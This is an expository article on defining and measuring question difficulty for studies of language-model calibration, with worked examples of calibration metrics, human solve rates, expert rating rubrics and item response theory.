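# Defining and measuring question difficulty for studies of model calibration

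## What it means for calibration to worsen with difficulty

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A person or program is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, argued that every weather prediction should carry a number showing how likely it was to come true. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed later research and concluded that experienced weather forecasters were quite well calibrated, while most other people were overconfident.

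Researchers now ask the same question about language models, the programs behind chatbots. Several recent studies report that a model's calibration gets worse as questions get harder. Measuring this requires an answer key, a set of reference answers used to score correctness. But users most need trustworthy confidence on questions that have no key, such as an open research problem or a diagnosis still in doubt. Readers therefore extend a trend measured on exam questions to questions that nobody can yet check.

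In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested calibration on open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. They had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, then try to settle them. After an audit, 87 problems remained. The model's average stated chance of success on these was 61.7%, but it settled nine of them, or 10.3%. The model picked the problems itself, so the result may not hold for open problems in general. Even so, the gap shows how much can depend on a calibration trend measured on other questions.

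### Confidence, accuracy and the measures built on them

Confidence here means the probability a model gives, in words or through its outputs, that its answer is correct. Researchers obtain it in three main ways:

- **Stated confidence.** They ask the model for a number, such as "80% sure".
- **Token probability.** A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. On a multiple-choice question a researcher can read off the probability of the letter B. For a longer answer, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of its tokens.
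- **Agreement between samples.** They put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness switched on, and count how often the same answer comes back.

These signals are not interchangeable. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, and calls for every evaluation to specify which signal it tests. Each signal also has defects. Agreement among five samples can only change in steps of 20 percentage points. Stated confidence is often rounded. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 91.4% of the figures ordinary chat models gave on one test were multiples of 5%. The paper also warns that token probability becomes biased once a model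 has written out its reasoning, because a text that already contains "the answer should be C" makes the letter C very likely to follow.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. The other measures combine accuracy with confidence, and a reader can calculate them by hand from ten invented answers.

| Answer | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right |
| 2 | 0.9 | right |
| 3 | 0.9 | right |
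| 4 | 0.9 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.9 | wrong |
| 6 | 0.3 | right |
| 7 | 0.3 | right |
| 8 | 0.3 | wrong |
| 9 | 0.3 | wrong |
| 10 | 0.3 | wrong |

The *calibration gap* is average confidence minus accuracy. If a model answers ten questions with an average confidence of 0.6 and gets five right, the gap is 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. The *calibration trend* is how this gap changes from easier to harder questions.

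*Expected calibration error* (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy inside groups of answers that have similar confidence, and then averages the differences without their signs:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. In the group at 0.9, three of five answers are right, a difference of 0.3. In the group at 0.3, two of five are right, a difference of 0.1. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.2. The gap was half as large because the model was overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, and the two errors partly cancelled. ECE is never smaller than the size of the gap but can be much larger, and small samples tend to inflate it.

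*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of average confidence. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting as half. The 5 right and 5 wrong answers in the table form 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs, the two tie in 12, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 4. AUROC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

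Good calibration does not make up for weak discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model with well-calibrated confidence, an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers also discarded 52% of the correct answers.

### Three claims that share one name

When a paper reports that "calibration gets worse" on harder questions, this may mean that the calibration gap rises, ECE rises, or discrimination falls. Any of these can happen while the other two stay the same. The invented sets below have 20 answers each, and accuracy always drops from 60% on the easier set to 40% on the harder one.

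| What changes | Set | Right answers at each confidence | Gap | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the gap rises | easier | 7 of 10 at 0.6; 5 of 10 at 0.4 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| | harder | 5 of 10 at 0.6; 3 of 10 at 0.4 | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Only ECE rises | easier | 7 of 10 at 0.7; 5 of 10 at 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| | harder | 5 of 10 at 0.7; 3 of 10 at 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
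| Only discrimination falls | easier | 7 of 10 at 0.7; 5 of 10 at 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| | harder | 8 of 20 at 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Where only the gap rises, the model's confidence stays the same while its accuracy falls by 20 points. The model goes from 10 points underconfident to 10 points overconfident, so a plot of ECE alone would show no change. Where only ECE rises, the model's confidence on the harder set is too extreme in both directions, and these errors cancel out in the average.

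The last case looks perfect by the first two measures, yet the model attaches the same 40% to every answer, so its confidence can't help identify the errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) states that, in general, constant confidence equal to overall accuracy yields an ECE of zero. Something close to this occurs in practice. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares stated confidence with an internal signal in a model that answers questions about images. On clean images the two looked the same on a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, but the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for the internal signal.

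Published results differ in which claim they support. Michael and colleagues measured the gap between confidence and the real probability of being right with their LifeEval test. Given a person's sex and minimum age, a model guesses the age at death and estimates how likely the guess is to fall within a set number of years of the truth. Official life tables supply the real probability. When the guess had to fall within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%, a gap of nearly 25 points. When the guess could be off by up to 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%, so the models were underconfident. The eleven models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

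*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also describes calibration that breaks down on hard questions, but its evidence concerns discrimination. The model Qwen2.5-32B had an AUROC of 0.781 on questions from the US medical licensing exam and 0.506 on specialist-level questions. The paper calls the first result "well calibrated", although AUROC cannot show whether average confidence was too high, too low or about right. If a model is 20 points overconfident on a recognisable type of question, its users can subtract 20 points from its confidence on those questions. Such an adjustment cannot help when confidence no longer ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, and the five corrections tried in the paper raised the AUROC to at most 0.507.

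The open conjectures show the opposite pattern. The ECE on them was very large, at 0.513, but the AUROC was still 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the model's probabilities were useful for choosing which problem to work on but badly wrong as chances of success.

Some papers use yet another yardstick, the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in which later information can overturn earlier conclusions, reports "calibration degradation" on this basis: for the model Gemma-4-31B, the score on hard problems rose by 0.157, to 0.201, between short and long chains of reasoning. A higher Brier score is worse, but calibration need not be the reason.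 Lichtenstein and colleagues set out a way of splitting the score, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, which for single chosen answers comes to:

Brier score = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + calibration term − resolution term

The calibration term is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The resolution term grows as accuracy differs more between confidence groups, so it is similar to a measure of discrimination. For the ten answers above, the sum is 0.25 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.29. The accuracy term can change the Brier score even when calibration stays perfect. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 95% confidence scores 0.0475. If it is right 70% of the time and always gives 70%, it scores 0.21. This increase is as large as the one in *DERELAB*. A study that relies on the Brier score should therefore report each term separately.

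### The hard-easy effect in people

Psychologists observed overconfidence rising with question difficulty long before language models existed. In experiments published in 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people two-choice general-knowledge questions and asked how likely their answer was to be correct, from 50% to 100%. People were overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern now known as the hard-easy effect. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reports that the switch from underconfidence to overconfidence came at around 75% correct, and attributes much of the effect to statistical artefacts.

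The earlier review by Lichtenstein and colleagues reports 16 experiments in which accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People lowered their confidence on harder questions, but not enough to match the drop in accuracy. To check whether splitting one long test into hard and easy parts had created the effect, the researchers gave 50 hard questions to one group and 50 easy ones to another. The results were essentially the same.

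### Hard for whom, and under what conditions

A *difficulty measure* is any rule that places questions on a scale from easy to hard. One of the simplest is the *solve rate*, the share of a specified group of people or models, called the *panel*, that answers a question correctly. A solve rate is defined only for a particular panel working under particular conditions.

Accuracy on the specialist medical questions varies widely with the model and its access to documents. Qwen2.5-32B answered 14.8% of them correctly, and 26.0% when She et al. let it consult five retrieved documents. On a sample of 200 of the questions, with no documents, Kimi-K2.6 reached 30.5% and Qwen3.7-Plus 57.5%. The format also affects accuracy, since blind guessing earns 10% on these ten-option questions and 25% on the four-option licensing exam. The order of difficulty depends on the solver too. She et al. list three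 benchmarks "of increasing difficulty" with the licensing exam first, but Qwen2.5-32B did better on the second (80.8%) than on the first (72.2%).

Difficulty also differs between people and language models. Michael and colleagues note that tasks that are difficult for humans can be quite easy for models, while models may struggle with things people find mundane. *Ask-E* (2026), an environment in which models write questions to specification, explicitly ties difficulty to particular models by naming a pair of them to set each target level. It then uses a separate model's failure rate to check that the questions for the harder target are harder.

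The claim that calibration worsens with difficulty is incomplete without a specified model and difficulty scale. A testable version would be "this model's calibration gap is larger on questions that fewer than 30% of final-year medical students answer correctly without books." The model may solve questions quite differently from the students, and a trend along the students' scale may disappear on a scale based on other models' answers.

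### Familiarity and ambiguity

Difficulty is often correlated with two other properties, familiarity and ambiguity. *Familiarity* is how often the question, its subject or a candidate answer appeared in a model's training data. A question is *ambiguous* if it has more than one defensible reading or answer. Either property can change a model's confidence or measured accuracy even when difficulty stays the same.

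Nobody has proved whether chess, played perfectly by both sides, ends in a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. The question is hard, but it has only one reading and people have discussed it for generations. A model will have seen "a draw" given as the expected result many times, which may raise its confidence without bringing it any closer to a proof.

The question "Every brellin has three tovs. How many tovs do four brellins have?" is unfamiliar but simple. The nouns are invented, so no model has seen them in training, but the answer is just three times four, or 12. If a model gives low confidence here, the cause is the strange words rather than the arithmetic.

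Familiarity with a subject does not always improve calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave psychology graduate students 50 questions on psychology and 50 on general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both sets, and their calibration was no better in their own field. This result comes from one group of people and may not hold for language models.

"What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous but easy. The answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state, and most solvers who know which one is meant will answer correctly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, attribute this kind of uncertainty to the input, since even a perfect model could not remove it. Their example, "What is the capital of this country?", lacks the context for a definite answer. If the answer key for the Georgia question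 lists only Tbilisi and a model answers Atlanta with 95% confidence, the scoring records a confident error. If half the panel also answered Atlanta, the question has a solve rate of about 50%, so it is grouped with the harder questions and adds to the apparent overconfidence on them.

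## Measuring difficulty with human solve rates and expert ratings

A solve rate is easy to compute, but it depends on researchers' choices about who is on the panel, how many people it includes, how long they have and whether they can guess. Other human measures use the time people take, their ratings as players or expert judgement. Some of these can rank questions that a solve rate cannot, but they have their own errors.

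### Solve rates

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems for high-school students, and reported how six university students did on 20 of them. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, three others solved 13, 14 and 15, and two with olympiad experience solved 18 each. The average solve rate was 72% across all six students and 90% for the two with olympiad experience.

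A panel is useful for a calibration study if its solve rates vary widely across the study's questions. Olympiad medallists would solve nearly every question on a school test, and schoolchildren would fail nearly every question in graduate physics, so solve rates from either group would be little help in ranking those questions by difficulty.

Time limits change what a solve rate measures. The six students had one hour and did every calculation by hand. One of the two who scored 18 had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and both of that student's errors were arithmetic slips. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that experts could in theory score 100% with enough time. A tight limit therefore makes long or laborious questions look hard. A language model works under different limits and may be able to run code. People may also run out of time before the last questions,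 and counting those blanks as errors lowers those questions' solve rates. Shuffling the order for each person spreads this effect evenly across questions, and recording "not reached" separately from "wrong" shows how large it was.

On multiple-choice questions, some people get the right answer by luck. The standard correction assumes that anyone who does not know the answer picks an option at random:

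corrected solve rate = (observed solve rate − chance) / (1 − chance)

If 40% of a panel answer a four-option question correctly, the solve rate corrected for guessing is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 20%. A ten-option question that 40% answer correctly looks equally hard before the correction, but its corrected rate is (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 33%.

The assumption of random guessing often fails. La Hadi, Alibasa and colleagues (2026), in *The "Easy Trap"*, analysed how 770 Indonesian undergraduates answered 32 four-option arithmetic questions without calculators. Only 34.2% solved 100 ÷ ½. The correction lowers this to 12% by assuming that students who didn't know the answer picked at random. But the most common wrong answers were 50 and 100, which the paper attributes to the belief that division makes numbers smaller. Students who hold that belief are not guessing, so 12% is probably too low. If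 a wrong option is tempting enough, the observed rate can fall below 25%, which makes the corrected rate negative. Reporting both rates is safer, as is asking for a written answer instead of offering options.

Small panels add random error. The standard error is the typical distance between the panel's solve rate and the rate in the population it came from. If a proportion p of n people answer correctly, it is:

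standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 15 of 30 people answer correctly, the standard error of the solve rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091, or about 9 percentage points, and the 95% range is roughly 32% to 68%. Thirty people are enough to distinguish a question that most people solve from one that most people fail, but not to reliably rank two questions with solve rates of 50% and 65%. With 770 students, the standard error for 100 ÷ ½ was 1.7 points.

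When nobody solves the question, as in a result of 0 of 30, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although some people in the population may well be able to solve it. If the true rate is p, the chance that all 30 people fail is (1 − p)^30. This chance falls to 5% when p is 9.5%, so a result of 0 of 30 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the size of the panel.

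| True solve rate | Chance that all 30 people fail |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

On a panel of 30 people, a question that one person in 100 can solve and a question that one in 1,000 can solve will usually both score 0, so the solve rate can't rank them. This is a serious problem for calibration studies because a model's overconfidence may keep growing among the questions that everyone on the panel fails, and the study can't detect it. Enlarging the panel is expensive and usually helps less than recruiting stronger people. Even if 300 people all fail a question, its true solve rate could still be 1%.

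### Completion time

Completion time can rank questions that everyone on the panel solves. Two questions may both have a solve rate of 100% even though one takes 30 seconds and the other takes 40 minutes.

METR, a research non-profit, measures what AI systems can do by how long tasks take skilled people. An AI system's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to complete software tasks that the system completes half the time. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR typically timed about four attempts by software engineers at each of its 228 tasks. It then took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

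Suppose three engineers finish a task in 10, 20 and 40 minutes. The geometric mean of their times is the cube root of 10 × 20 × 40, which is 20 minutes. A fourth engineer who gives up after three hours does not change this figure, even though the failed attempt is good evidence that the task is hard. A study that uses completion time should therefore also report the solve rate.

Completion time works as a difficulty scale only if skilled people can finish the tasks, an hour of tedious work indicates as much difficulty as an hour spent looking for an idea, and tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Nguyen and Fithian examined the last condition by estimating each task's difficulty for 26 AI systems and comparing it with the human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from 3-minute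 to 30-minute tasks therefore increased difficulty for AI systems much less than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the time grows tenfold in both cases. A calibration study comparing 3-minute and 30-minute questions might find no trend simply because the two groups were about equally hard for the model. The relationship may also be much weaker outside software, as METR found for video understanding.

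Public records of solving times cost less but are harder to interpret. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) measured the difficulty of 50 problems using records from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by programming. The site starts the clock when it publishes a problem, so a long time may only mean that someone started late. To limit this, Holmes and Schmitt took the geometric mean of the five fastest times, since those solvers probably began soon after publication. They note that this probably understates the time a broader pool of strong solvers would need. The result also depends on how many people took part. The five fastest of 10,000 people will usually beat the five fastest of 500, even if the problem is no easier.

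Timing people under controlled conditions avoids most of these problems but, as *BRIDGE* (2026) notes, every benchmark then needs its own human study.

### Player and contest ratings

Contests and online games supply results from far more people than a research team could recruit. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng et al., 2024) used such results to label three sets of questions by difficulty. One set comes from the US mathematics competitions AMC, AIME and HMMT, which publish the percentage of entrants who solved each problem. These percentages are not comparable between competitions because the entrants differ. A problem that 30% of middle-school students solve is much easier than one that 30% of invited high-school students solve. To correct for this, Ding and colleagues used item response theory, which estimates the ability of the solvers and the difficulty of the questions together.

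The other two sets contain programming problems from the website Codeforces and chess puzzles from Lichess. Both sites rate their users, much as chess federations rate players. Ding and colleagues treated each attempt at a problem as a game between the user and the problem. If the user fails, the problem wins and its rating goes up, and it goes up more if the user is strong. In the classic Elo system, the user's chance of success is:

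chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((problem's rating − user's rating) / 400))

Under Elo, a user rated 1500 has a 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%, chance of solving a problem rated 1900. The difficulty labels in *Easy2Hard-Bench* come from Glicko-2, a refinement of Elo that tracks how uncertain each rating is and allows for users who improve or decline over time.

Because the rating accounts for who attempted each problem, it can distinguish by difficulty between problems that nearly everyone fails, if some very strong users have tried them. But Codeforces users choose which problems to attempt, and weaker users who skip a hard problem leave no failure on record. The estimates can also be rough. *Easy2Hard-Bench* gives one easy programming problem a difficulty of 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an uncertainty of 0.122, while the difficulties of all the programming problems have a spread of only 0.190. Ding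 and colleagues also rescaled each set separately, so a chess puzzle and a programming problem that both score 0.5 are not equally hard in any useful sense.

Contest conditions can also differ from those of the model test. AMC entrants choose from a list of options, whereas the models in *Easy2Hard-Bench* have to write out an answer to the same problems. Entrants can guess the correct option, so the raw percentages make the problems look easier than they are in the written format. The statistical model that Ding and colleagues used can include a term for guessing, but it cannot correct for other help from the options, such as the chance to check an answer against the list.

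### Expert ratings and grade levels

Experts can rate a question that nobody has yet attempted, so their ratings are useful for new and very hard material. According to Ding and colleagues, the difficulty label in GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, is the average of two expert validators' ratings on a four-point scale. If both validators give whole numbers, the average can take only seven values. A question rated 2 and 4 gets the same label as a question rated 3 and 3, so the label hides disagreement. If different pairs of experts rate different questions, a pair that tends to give low ratings can also make its questions look easier than another pair would.

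Competition mathematics has a more detailed scale, from the website Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), which rates problems from 1 to 10, mostly by contest and position within it. *Less is More Tokens* (2025) reproduces the AoPS standard, which describes all its levels as estimates that refer to averages. For instance, problems 4 to 6 of the AIME are at level 3, and problems 13 to 15 are at level 6. Organisers fix the order before the contest, so a problem's position reflects how hard they expected it to be. *Omni-MATH* (2024), a benchmark of olympiad problems, uses AoPS ratings in steps as fine as 0.25, which is more precision than an estimated average can support.

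Hendrycks and colleagues also followed AoPS when they labelled the MATH problems, but with only five levels. They put AIME problems at level 5, so problems that AoPS rates anywhere from 3 to 6 can share a single MATH level. A plot by MATH level will not show a calibration gap that grows across that range. They also assigned levels within each of seven subjects, from 1 for the easiest problems to 5 for the hardest, although prealgebra is generally easier than precalculus. A study that pools the subjects therefore mixes problems of quite different difficulty at the same level. Plotting the calibration trend separately for each subject avoids this.

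Before using ratings, researchers should check how well the raters agree. A common index, r_WG, compares the variance of the ratings a question received with the variance expected from raters who pick levels at random:

r_WG = 1 − (observed variance / variance of random ratings)

On a scale with six levels, random ratings have a variance of 35/12, or about 2.92. Ratings of 3, 3 and 4 have a variance of 0.33, so r_WG is 0.89. Ratings of 2, 3 and 4 have a variance of 1, so r_WG is 0.66. Researchers generally regard 0.7 as good agreement. If three raters give every question a 3, r_WG is 1, but the ratings don't distinguish easy questions from hard ones, so the study should also report how widely ratings vary between questions.

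Asking people which of two questions is harder avoids coarse levels. Ding and colleagues did this with 50 participants to check difficulty labels they had derived from models' results. Many participants found it hard to rank pairs of science or common-sense questions but reported no such trouble with arithmetic word problems.

Raters can also agree with each other and all be wrong in the same direction. One likely cause is that they have seen the answer. For example, a question might ask how many matches it takes to find the winner of a knockout tournament with 100 players. The answer is 99, because every match eliminates one player and 99 players must be eliminated. The question looks trivial to someone who has read that explanation, but someone who hasn't may start adding up rounds and lose count. A rater who has read the solution judges how hard it is to follow, which can be very different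 from how hard it is to find. People who rate questions they wrote themselves always have this problem, because they already know the solution.

To keep the answer key from influencing their ratings, raters can answer each question themselves and rate its difficulty before they see the key. Their answers and response times are also useful data. This method fails on trick questions, because a rater who falls for the trap will call the question easy. Asking for a second rating after revealing the key can help identify these cases.

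Grade levels are another form of expert judgement, made by the people who write the curriculum. They show when pupils are supposed to learn something, but not how many master it. La Hadi and colleagues gave undergraduates questions that match the Indonesian curriculum for grades 3 to 7. On 100 ÷ ½, 66% failed, and more than half could not work out ⅔ − ⅗. Only 38.4% chose the right estimate for 12/13 + 7/8, which is close to 2, and 19 and 21 were common wrong answers. Sorting these questions by grade would therefore have put some of the hardest among the easiest. La Hadi and colleagues call the difficulty implied by the curriculum "curricular" and the difficulty that learners experience "cognitive".

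### Rubrics that score a question's demands

A single rating also doesn't show why a question is hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single rating with 18 scales, one for each kind of demand a question can make. Eleven concern abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five concern knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The remaining two are atypicality, or how unusual the question is, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person needs to read and complete it. A separate percentage shows how likely a guess is to be wrong.

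Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+, and every level has a description and three examples. On the quantitative reasoning scale, working out how much flour 18 cookies need from a recipe for 12 is at level 2, and using calculus to find the volume of a rotated shape is at level 4. Zhou and colleagues annotated each question by sending it to OpenAI's GPT-4o with the rubric for one scale and instructing the model to reason step by step before giving a whole number from 0 to 5. They repeated this for every scale. One question about a 58-year-old man received a 5 for knowledge of applied science (which includes medicine), a 3 for logical reasoning, a 2 for quantitative reasoning and a 0 for understanding other minds. The team annotated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way.

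Five of the researchers checked the method by rating 50 questions on each scale, with three people per question. Their agreement, measured by r_WG, averaged 0.83 and was lowest, at 0.70, for knowledge of the social sciences and humanities. They attributed their disagreements to misread terms, gaps in their own knowledge, cultural differences and, possibly, fatigue. They settled the larger differences by discussion and the smaller ones by majority vote, then compared the resulting ratings with GPT-4o's and found an average r_WG of 0.86. The instructions to GPT-4o did not include the answer key, but the model may have worked out some answers before rating.

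These levels come from comparing each question with the rubric, so adding weaker people or newer models to a study changes solve rates but not the levels. Zhou and colleagues did design the scales with human solve rates in mind. As a rule of thumb, they intended level 2 for questions that about one person in 10 can solve, level 3 for one in 100, and so on up to one in 10,000 at level 5. They did not measure these rates for each question, and a panel of 30 could not have done so, because it would usually score 0 of 30 at both levels 4 and 5. The rubrics can rank such questions, but only as well as the rater applies them, and a different model might assign different levels.

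To test whether the levels predict success, the team trained a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 language models. Each predictor used a question's 18 levels and its guessing percentage to estimate the probability that the model would answer correctly. For comparison, the team fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to make the same prediction from the question's text. The AUROC and ECE below are computed from the predictors' probabilities, not the 15 models' own confidence, and are averages weighted toward the more accurate models.

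| Questions to predict | AUROC from levels | AUROC from text | ECE from levels | ECE from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from known tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The levels predict success about as well as the text does on known tasks, and their predictions degrade less on unfamiliar material. This is good evidence that they capture something that makes questions hard for language models. However, an AUROC of 0.75 means that many questions are still ranked in the wrong order. The AUROC also fell more for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, for which it dropped from 0.85 on known tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

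Measuring a calibration trend requires a single difficulty scale, so researchers who use the rubrics have to reduce 18 numbers to one. They could use the predictor's estimated chance of failure, but the predictor is trained on the tested model's own results, so this scale would differ for every model. Zhou and colleagues instead keep the levels fixed. They study one demand at a time and keep a question only if none of its other demands has a higher level. A question at level 3 for logical reasoning would count towards that scale only if all its other levels were 3 or lower. This filter reduces the sample, leaving 3,785 of the 16,108 questions for knowledge of natural science.

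The existing annotations also cover very few high-quality questions at level 5 or above, and the best of the 15 models, o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly. For stronger models, Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder questions and a second rubric that divides the current 5+ category into levels from 5 to 10+.

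## Estimating difficulty with item response theory

Solve rates from different panels are not comparable, as in the US mathematics competitions. Suppose half of a panel of weak models solve question A, and half of a panel of strong models solve question B. Both solve rates are 50%, but B is harder. The same problem arises when a study pools published results from several benchmarks.

Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human tests, avoids this by placing ability and difficulty on one scale.

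### The one-parameter model

The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on a question of difficulty 2. The curve has the same shape as in the Elo system, and one unit on this scale equals about 174 Elo points.

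If every model in the weak panel has ability −1 and every model in the strong panel has ability 2, then question A has difficulty −1 and question B has difficulty 2. A new model with ability 0.5 would have an 82% chance of answering A correctly and an 18% chance of answering B correctly.

When the models' abilities are known, the estimated difficulty is the value at which the expected number of correct answers equals the observed number. Suppose models with abilities −1, 1 and 3 each answer a question 10 times and get 15 of the 30 answers right. At difficulty 1, their chances of a correct answer are 12%, 50% and 88%, which gives 15 expected correct answers, so the estimate is 1.

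Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prefer item response theory (IRT) to failure rates because difficulty should depend on both how many models fail a question and how capable those models are. The one-parameter IRT model meets this requirement only when different sets of models answer different questions. If each model answers every question the same number of times, two questions with the same number of correct answers get the same difficulty, whichever models succeeded. The one-parameter model then ranks the questions exactly as their solve rates do.

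The item response model keeps the questions in the same order but changes the spacing between them. For a panel of equally able models, a rise in solve rate from 50% to 60% changes the estimated difficulty by 0.4 units, and a rise from 89% to 99% changes it by 2.5. The item response model therefore adds nothing to a calibration study that uses one complete panel and only sorts questions into easy, medium and hard thirds, but it helps if the study combines panels, adds questions later or plots calibration along a continuous scale.

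### Slope and guessing

The two-parameter model adds a number for how sharply each question separates weaker from stronger models:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(slope × (difficulty − ability)))

Psychometricians call this number the question's discrimination. It is unrelated to the discrimination of a model's confidence, so calling it the slope avoids confusion. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives an example of a question with a slope of about 2.45. A model half a unit above the question's difficulty has a 77% chance of answering correctly, and a model half a unit below it has a 23% chance. With a slope of 0.5, the chances would be 56% and 44%, and the answers would be weak evidence of which model is better.

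The three-parameter model adds a floor for guessing, which is 0.25 on a question with four options:

chance = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(slope × (difficulty − ability)))

With a slope of 1, the floor raises the chance that a model of ability 1 correctly answers a question of difficulty 2 from 27% to 45%. Fitting the one-parameter model to that 45% would give a difficulty of 1.2, so leaving out the floor makes hard multiple-choice questions look much easier than they are. The floor can differ from the rate of blind guessing. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes it as the success rate of a minimally capable model, which also includes correct answers reached without the relevant knowledge by means other than guessing.

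The one-parameter model is usually enough for questions with written answers and a small panel of models. Multiple-choice questions also need a floor parameter for guessing, which researchers often set to one divided by the number of options because a small panel rarely provides enough data to estimate it. Slopes are worth estimating when questions differ a lot in how well they separate stronger models from weaker ones and the panel is large enough to measure those differences.

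Twelve models are probably too few to estimate slopes reliably. Sun and colleagues compared the one- and two-parameter models on 25 benchmarks, using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The one-parameter model scored better on 21. On the other four, the two-parameter fits showed signs of unreliable estimation, severe on one benchmark and milder on the other three. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) fitted slopes with far more models, using 140 on one benchmark and 2,211 on six others.

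### Questions that stronger models fail more often

On a sound question, stronger models succeed more often than weaker ones. If weaker models do better, the slope is negative and the question or its answer key may be flawed.

Suppose six models score 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 80% and 90% on the rest of a test. Only the three strongest solve question C, and only the three weakest solve question D. Both questions have a solve rate of 50%, but the correlation between solving the question and the score on the rest of the test is +0.89 for C and −0.89 for D. One likely cause of the negative correlation is that the answer key for D lists a wrong answer, which weaker models choose by mistake.

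In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) proved that, under the one-parameter model, success on any question must correlate positively with the total score. They used a related correlation between pairs of questions to pick out the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. Reviewers found flaws in up to 84% of them. In one case, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", the format the question used for prices.

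The one-parameter model gives every question the same positive slope, and Qu and colleagues' method also doesn't allow negative slopes. In such models, a question with a wrong answer key may simply look very hard.

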